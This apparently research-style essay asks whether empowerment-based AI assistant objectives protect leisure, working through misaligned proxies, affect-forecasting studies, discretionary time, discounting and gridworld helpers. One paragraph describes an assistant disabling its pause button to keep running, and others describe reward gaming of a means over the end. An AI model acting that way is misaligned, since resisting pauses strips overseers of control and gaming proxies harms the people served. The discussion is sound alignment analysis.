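*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an objective covers only some of the things a person values. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the person is better off with more of each, but all of them draw on limited resources. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that rewards only some of the attributes.

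If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards, so the optimization would not have settled.

Time is one such limited resource. Suppose a person has 16 waking hours and values building options through work and study, enjoying time with friends, and caring for a sick parent. The care is unpleasant and opens up no options. Each activity adds the square root of its hours to the value of the day, so the first hour of an activity adds more than the eighth. The person spends 8 hours on building options and 4 on each of the other activities. An assistant then rearranges the day to maximize an objective that uses the same square roots but may omit some of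 the activities.

| What the objective includes | Options | Friends | Parent | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant (current day) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6.83 |
| Options only | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Options and pleasure | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5.66 |
| All three | 5⅓ | 5⅓ | 5⅓ | 6.93 |

An assistant that maximizes only empowerment removes leisure because its objective omits it. Adding a pleasure term recovers more than half of the loss, but the day is still worse than before the assistant intervened because the person no longer visits their parent. A list of goods would give the same result if it included friendship but nobody had thought to add caring for parents. So would a preference-based term if the assistant had never seen the person visit their parent.

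The example understates how much leisure an option-counting assistant would protect. Someone who never rests or sees anyone will soon be able to do less, so the assistant would preserve some leisure to maintain that person's abilities. Only leisure beyond that amount would be at risk. Cannell's long-horizon argument would make empowerment an unusually safe proxy, but it applies better to decisions about a career than to decisions about a single day.

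Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the minimum is not always a disaster. They prove that the person's losses can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the 16-hour day, no activity can fall below zero hours, so the person's loss from options-only planning stops at 2.83. If each activity instead added the logarithm of its hours to the day's value, that value would fall without limit as the time with friends approached zero.

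Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below where it started, whichever two of the four attributes the designers include. A designer who tested a wellbeing term for a few weeks might therefore see only the improvement.

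Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from affecting the omitted attributes. If the assistant with the pleasure term could not change the 4 hours with the parent, it would split the other 12 evenly between options and friends, and the day would be worth 6.90. The other is for the person to revise the objective regularly. From that day, the person could ask the assistant to balance options against care, which would give 5 hours of options, 6 with friends and 5 with the parent, worth 6.92. Further rounds would approach the even split among all three.

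Both remedies have drawbacks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Regular revision works only if the person keeps telling the assistant what currently matters most, and an empowerment objective was meant to work without that information.

Options are largely a means to other things, so empowerment objectives risk rewarding the means over the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves in a simple model that even a small reward for a means can lead a system to abandon the end. Suppose that reaching the real goal gives a reward of 100, but the system must then spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again, for an average of about 0.1 per step. If the objective also gives 5 per step for waiting at the stage just before the goal, the system gets about fifty times as much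 reward by waiting forever. Similarly, an assistant that credited savings every day might keep someone saving for a long trip and never encourage them to take it. This is a reason to credit the trip itself, but it also means a designer cannot assume that a small reward will have a small effect.

### Are short-term values easier to learn?

Cannell plans to learn people's values only for the short term, partly because he claims that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift. Byrnes replied that these are the values that determine what kind of future people get, and that people care about how their values change. Another commenter, JenniferRM, doubted that people have a consistent set of values to learn, because others regularly exploit people's contradictory choices.

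For an assistant planning an evening, the important claim is that the short term is easy enough to model. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly test it.

Averages over many people are fairly predictable. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how intensely people smiled while using their phones. The daily pattern of smiling correlated at 0.80 with the pattern found by the Day Reconstruction Method, and the weekly pattern correlated at 0.92 with national survey data on happiness.

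Feelings at individual moments are much harder to predict. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, asked 133 adults about their feelings five times a day for two weeks, while their phones recorded location, calls and screen use. The simplest forecast was the person's own average from earlier in the study. For positive feelings, it explained 36% of the variation, and its average error was 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A neural network that also used the phone data was essentially no better, with an average error of 0.70. For negative feelings, the network reduced the error slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62.

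*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found much the same using smartwatch and phone data from 242 outpatients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Models adapted to each person did far better than models that treated everyone alike, but the best one barely beat using the person's own average as the prediction.

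That benchmark is useless for a wellbeing term. If the forecast always equals the person's average, dinner, television and the course get the same rating, and the term never changes which evening the assistant chooses. A forecast can credit leisure only by predicting departures from that average, and Zhu and colleagues found almost no ability to do so for positive feelings.

Sensors can pick up some information about how people feel. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* covers 245 people with depression. Its models did better than chance on 12 of 15 questions about feelings, interest and pleasure, even for people whose data the researchers had not used in training. But an assistant that has to choose between two pleasant evenings would need predictions that are more than just better than chance.

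Assistants that talk with people have better evidence, because people can describe how they feel. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to read short texts by American service workers about how they were feeling. Its estimates of pleasantness correlated at 0.667 with the writers' own ratings. The best system for forecasting how the next rating would change worked without the text, using only the person's recent ratings and a profile of how their ratings tended to move. Its forecasts correlated at 0.675 with the actual changes, but a baseline that used only the latest rating reached 0.615, probably because people who feel unusually good or bad tend to return to normal.

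A current description also improved predictions in Wang, Nepal and colleagues' *PULSE* (2026), a system in which a language model searches cancer survivors' phone data to predict whether they want to change how they feel at a given moment. Its balanced accuracy was 74% when it also had a diary entry from that moment and 65% when it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with a person's writing or questionnaire answers, language models have trouble telling people apart. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of characteristics such as personality, anxiety and depression with people's own reports. The correlations averaged 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models and 0.39 for Chiron, a model that Ye and colleagues trained for the purpose. They also say that general-purpose models tend to overstate desirable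 traits and understate differences between people, which would be a particular problem for someone like Ben.

Cannell may still be right that short-term values are easier to learn than long-term ones. None of these studies tested forecasts of what people will want in ten years, and those would probably be less accurate. But even short-term values may be too hard to learn, and these studies, like the time-use surveys, cover only activities that people had chosen.

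### How much survives a small term?

If forecasts are this weak, a designer might cap the wellbeing term so that a whole evening's enjoyment can add at most $B$ bits. An evening that leads the alternatives by more than $B$ bits of empowerment then scores highest, however wrong the ratings are.

If credit for enjoyment is capped at 1.5 bits, dinner can score up to 3.5 bits, including 2 from its options. That can beat the course, which has 3 bits before any credit for enjoyment. The pleasure device described earlier leaves the person with no options, so it can score at most 1.5 bits, less than dinner gets from its options alone. The cap does not help against a pill that raises ratings without changing options.

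The cap must cover the assistant's whole planning period. A limit of 1.5 bits per evening adds up to 10.5 bits a week, enough to offset a 1,400-fold reduction in someone's options. People with few options again get the least protection, because someone who can reach only two outcomes has just 1 bit to lose, which is less than the cap.

The effect of an added term also depends on how hard the assistant maximizes. If the assistant chooses actions the way Heitzig and Potham's does, a term capped at $B$ can multiply the odds of one action over another by at most $2^{\beta B}$, where $\beta$ is now the degree of maximization. With a cap of 1.5 bits, that factor is about 3 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 180 when $\beta$ is 5. Heitzig and Potham advise against full maximization because their metrics will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

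Some benefits of a goal-agnostic objective disappear as soon as the weight on experienced wellbeing is above zero. The designer has to choose a theory of welfare and maintain a measure of wellbeing. The effect on privacy depends on the measure. A table of survey averages requires no personal data beyond what is needed to recognize the activity, but a forecast for a particular person requires ratings, diaries or sensor records, even if its weight is small.

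Other benefits weaken gradually. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the assistant usually leaves its pause button working, but it may disable the button if a pause would reduce the person's power too much. If people enjoy their evenings more while the assistant is running, a wellbeing term counts that lost enjoyment against every pause. A cap on the term keeps this penalty small, but without one the penalty grows with the term's weight and gives the assistant more reason to keep itself running.

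The same is true of protection against bad forecasts. An error of 0.7 points, typical in Zhu and colleagues' study, adds up to 2.1 rating-hours over a three-hour evening. At 0.36 bits per rating-hour, the weight at which dinner first beats the course, that error equals about 0.8 bits, less than the course's lead. At 3.7, the weight television needed, the same error equals nearly 8 bits, so one mistaken forecast could outweigh the loss of more than 99% of a person's options.

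## Can leisure be protected without rating it?

A designer who finds evenings hard to rate accurately could try to make room for leisure without ratings, but the assistant would then be unable to distinguish a good evening from an empty one. It could count free hours, care less about the distant future, pursue power less hard, or only clear obstacles out of the person's way. In the three-hour example, dinner with friends and a dull night of television leave the same number of outcomes within reach, so none of these approaches would give the assistant a reason to favour the dinner.

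### Counting free hours

Free time can be treated as a resource, like money. *Discretionary Time* (Goodin, Rice and colleagues, 2008) defines discretionary time as what remains after the time a person strictly needs to spend earning an income, running a household and looking after their body. It distinguishes this from spare time, which is what remains after the time the person actually spends on these things.

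The difference matters for people who work long hours by choice. Parliament of Australia's *Who's really time poor* reports that Goodin worked 60 to 70 hours a week in a job he loved, and asked whether he was as disadvantaged as someone who works those hours to survive. His team found that lone mothers had 27 fewer discretionary hours a week than people in childless couples with two earners, a gap that the main time-use studies don't show.

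Rice, Goodin and Parpo (2006), in *The Temporal Welfare State*, set out the calculation for a week of 168 hours:

$$D = 168 - n_{\text{paid}} - n_{\text{house}} - n_{\text{care}}$$

Each $n$ is a number of necessary hours. For paid work, it is travel time plus the hours a person must work, at their own wage, to bring the household up to a poverty line of half the median income, adjusted for household size. For housework, it is half the median hours for similar households. For personal care, which includes sleeping and eating, it is 80% of the median, or about 70 hours.

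Suppose someone earns $25 an hour after tax and needs $400 a week to reach the poverty line. That takes 16 hours of work, plus 2 hours of travel over two working days. If they also need 12 hours for housework and 56 for personal care, they have 168 − 18 − 12 − 56 = 82 discretionary hours. If they actually spend 45 hours on work and travel, 20 on housework and 70 on personal care, they have only 33 spare hours.

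Rice and colleagues found similar gaps among people aged 25 to 54 in households with at least one earner, using surveys from 1989 to 2003:

| Country | Spare hours a week | Discretionary hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.5 | 80.3 |
| Australia | 29.6 | 78.2 |
| Germany | 35.7 | 81.1 |
| France | 30.0 | 76.1 |
| Sweden | 30.2 | 85.2 |

The French and the Swedes had almost the same amount of spare time, but the Swedes could have kept 9 more hours a week free than the French could.

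The calculation requires no ratings, but it depends on several judgments about what is necessary. Rice and colleagues used 80% for personal care because 50% would have left people about five hours a day to sleep, eat and wash. The higher figure counts 21 more hours a week as necessary. They also divide a household's necessary housework in proportion to what each adult already does. If one partner does three quarters of the housework, the formula treats three quarters of the minimum as necessary for that partner, even if the other could easily do more.

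Work beyond what is needed to reach the poverty line counts as a choice, although many employers don't offer a 16-hour week. Seeing friends also counts as a choice because it belongs to none of the three categories of necessary activity. Goodin and colleagues acknowledge that they define necessity by a social standard, not a physical one, and that about a tenth of people fall below each of the three lines.

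Adding discretionary time to the option count does not improve the dinner's ranking. The course, the dinner and television each use three discretionary hours, so the course still leads by 1 bit. Its lead may even grow, because if the course raises the person's pay from $25 to $32 an hour, they can earn $400 in 12.5 hours instead of 16, which adds 3.5 discretionary hours to every later week. An assistant that counted these hours would have a good reason to look for better pay or cheaper childcare, but no reason to let the person stop and enjoy the extra time.

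Instead of rating leisure, a designer could reserve time for it, for example by forbidding the assistant from booking work or courses on more than four evenings a week. At least three evenings would stay free, whatever the person did with them. The designer would have to decide which activities count toward the limit and how many evenings to reserve.

More free time is not always better. *Discretionary Time and Life Satisfaction* (Sharif, Mogilner Holmes and Hershfield, 2021) studied the question with two large datasets and two experiments. In The Washington Post's *Having too much or too little free time can be harmful* (2021), Sharif put the best amount at roughly two to five hours a day. People with less felt stressed, while people with much more felt a lack of productivity and purpose. How people use the time also matters, so an assistant that counted only hours could not tell whether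 abundant free time was good for someone. UCLA Anderson Review's *Too Much Free Time?* attributes the harm to solitude or a lack of productive activity, and reports that even abundant free time can bring happiness when people spend it on meaningful pursuits.

### Caring less about the distant future

The course's extra bit can last for years, so an assistant with a long horizon gives it a lot of credit. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's. The assistant would then favor trading some of the person's long-term wealth and options for short-term ones. Cannell warns against taking this too far, because his argument that maximizing power also serves people's values depends on a long horizon.

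Suppose the course leads to a qualification after ten weeks, which gives the person 1 extra bit every day from then on. Dinner leads to invitations that give 1 extra bit a day for a week, starting at once. If the assistant multiplies the value of each later day by $\gamma$, dinner scores higher when

$$1 - \gamma^{7} > \gamma^{70}$$

The left side represents the week of invitations and the right side everything from day 70 onwards. The assistant chooses dinner only if it discounts the future by more than about 2.5% a day. At that rate, a bit a year from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit today, so the assistant would give almost no weight to whether the person could pay next year's rent. Someone who would accept $105 next year instead of $100 now discounts far more slowly, and an assistant that matched their rate would still book the course.

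The same example supports Zhao's objection that a fixed cutoff between the short and long term can easily be too short or too long. With a cutoff of one hour, the assistant might favour keeping the person at home with every plan still open, much as the lunar lander's copilot tended to hover. With a cutoff of ten years, it would favour the course every evening. A cutoff of one month would exclude the qualification, so the assistant would favour dinner, but only because of the invitations. If the friends were moving abroad the next morning, dinner would tie with television.

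Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors, one for how quickly more distant goals lose relevance to the person and one for how much the assistant favours near-term power. The first can change the result even without invitations. Suppose the course's eight outcomes are 70 days away and dinner's four are one day away. With a factor of 0.99 a day and an exponent of 2, the course's outcomes add up to about 2 and dinner's to about 3.9, so dinner leads the course by 1 bit. Television has the same lead because its four outcomes are also one day away.

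To match the person's own discount rate, the assistant would also have to ask what it is or infer it from past choices. Past choices can be ambiguous, since someone who spends each paycheck by the weekend may be impatient, poor or bad at budgeting.

### Pursuing power less hard

Heitzig and Potham's assistant maximizes softly, which means it favours higher-scoring actions but does not always choose them. A low degree of maximization, $\beta$, guards against errors in the measure of power, but the assistant will then sometimes take actions that reduce people's power even by that measure.

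Soft maximization sometimes selects leisure, but only by chance. When $\beta$ is zero, the assistant books the course, dinner and television a third of the time each. Any higher value favours the course, so dinner never gets more than a third of the evenings, and it always gets as many as television.

Dinner's share also depends on how many alternatives the assistant considers. If it lists nine television programmes as separate choices, each leaving 4 outcomes, dinner's share at $\beta = 1$ falls from a quarter to 8%, although the dinner itself is unchanged.

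Power can also be a constraint while the assistant optimizes something else. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of requiring that long-term power never decrease, or that it never fall below its starting level. They warn that either requirement might make the problem infeasible, meaning that no available plan meets the requirement, and they analyse soft maximization instead.

The three-hour evening shows how this could happen. Before it begins, the person can reach 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, and every way of spending it leaves fewer. If the constraint applies to the number of bits left at the end of the evening, the choices are:

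| Minimum | Evenings that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| 4 bits, so no loss | None |
| 3 bits | Course |
| 2 bits | Course, dinner or television |

Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term power is less strict because it accounts for options that open up later. But aging reduces what most people can do, so either condition could eventually fail for a person, however well the assistant planned.

The two conditions also differ in whether people may use up power they have gained. Suppose a year of courses raises someone's power from 4 bits to 5. The assistant can help them take a long trip that uses up the extra bit if power only has to stay at or above its starting level, but not if power must never decrease.

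A minimum of 2 bits of empowerment protects the person from the pleasure device described earlier, which leaves them with zero. The minimum doesn't choose among the three ordinary evenings, so the result depends on what else the assistant optimizes. If it minimizes cost, it will probably choose television. If it maximizes enjoyment, the designer still has to rate evenings, but the minimum now applies to empowerment instead of the ratings. If it carries out the person's requests, the person can ask for dinner.

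### Clearing the way and standing aside

An assistant that only removes obstacles lets the person decide how to use their time. The gridworld experiment that Cannell's post describes shows how easily a helper can become an obstacle. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a leader program to fetch an apple on a small grid, then trained a helper that knew nothing about the apple.

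In one layout, a door stood between the leader and the apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow hallway, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the helper looked when counting squares (1, 3 or 12) and how much weight it gave to later moments.

When the helper looked far ahead and gave later moments a high weight, it held the door open and stayed out of the hallway. With the weight still high but only a short lookahead, it blocked the hallway entrance, because a leader inside could reach few squares in the next step or two.

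Twelve steps were enough to cross the whole grid, so the leader could walk into the hallway and back out, and entering it no longer reduced the leader's options. An evening with friends is different, because the person can't get the three hours back.

Looking further ahead did not help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method from a year earlier. The helper using it held the door open when it looked 2 to 5 steps ahead and kept out of the hallway when it looked 1 or 2 steps ahead, so only a horizon of 2 steps worked in both layouts. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this was because the method's estimate of the leader's empowerment partly measured the helper's own.

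In another test, which had no map, a helper shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom would use only two. When the helper maximized their choice, about 8% of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed, compared with 34% when it shared the resources out at random. A helper trained on what the consumers wanted did no better. This is encouraging for an assistant that supplies what people need and leaves the rest to them, though Franzmeyer and colleagues say that increasing choice does not guarantee that people get what they want.

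A designer could avoid the hallway failure with a rule that the assistant may add options but may not remove them or choose among them. In the three-hour example, the assistant could find a babysitter, check that the course has places and leave the decision to the person. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest a related remedy of turning the helper's task into a constrained optimization problem.

The assistant could also promise not to fill or interrupt certain evenings. Heitzig and Potham show that, under idealized assumptions, an assistant that can bind itself in advance scores at least as well on their measure if it does, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave. A person is more likely to invite friends for Friday if they know the assistant won't schedule anything else that evening.

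This approach lets the person judge how to spend the evening, but an assistant with limited time still has to decide which obstacles to clear first. Suppose television is available, the course requires an application by tonight, and dinner requires a babysitter. The assistant has time either to complete the application, which would make 12 outcomes reachable, or to find a babysitter, which would make 8 reachable. If it ranks obstacles by how many outcomes they block, it will complete the application, and the parents will stay at home.

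The rule also does little for someone who wants company but has stopped looking for it. If they spend every free evening watching television, nothing is blocking what they are trying to do. The assistant would need some idea of what they are missing before it could treat their loneliness as an obstacle.
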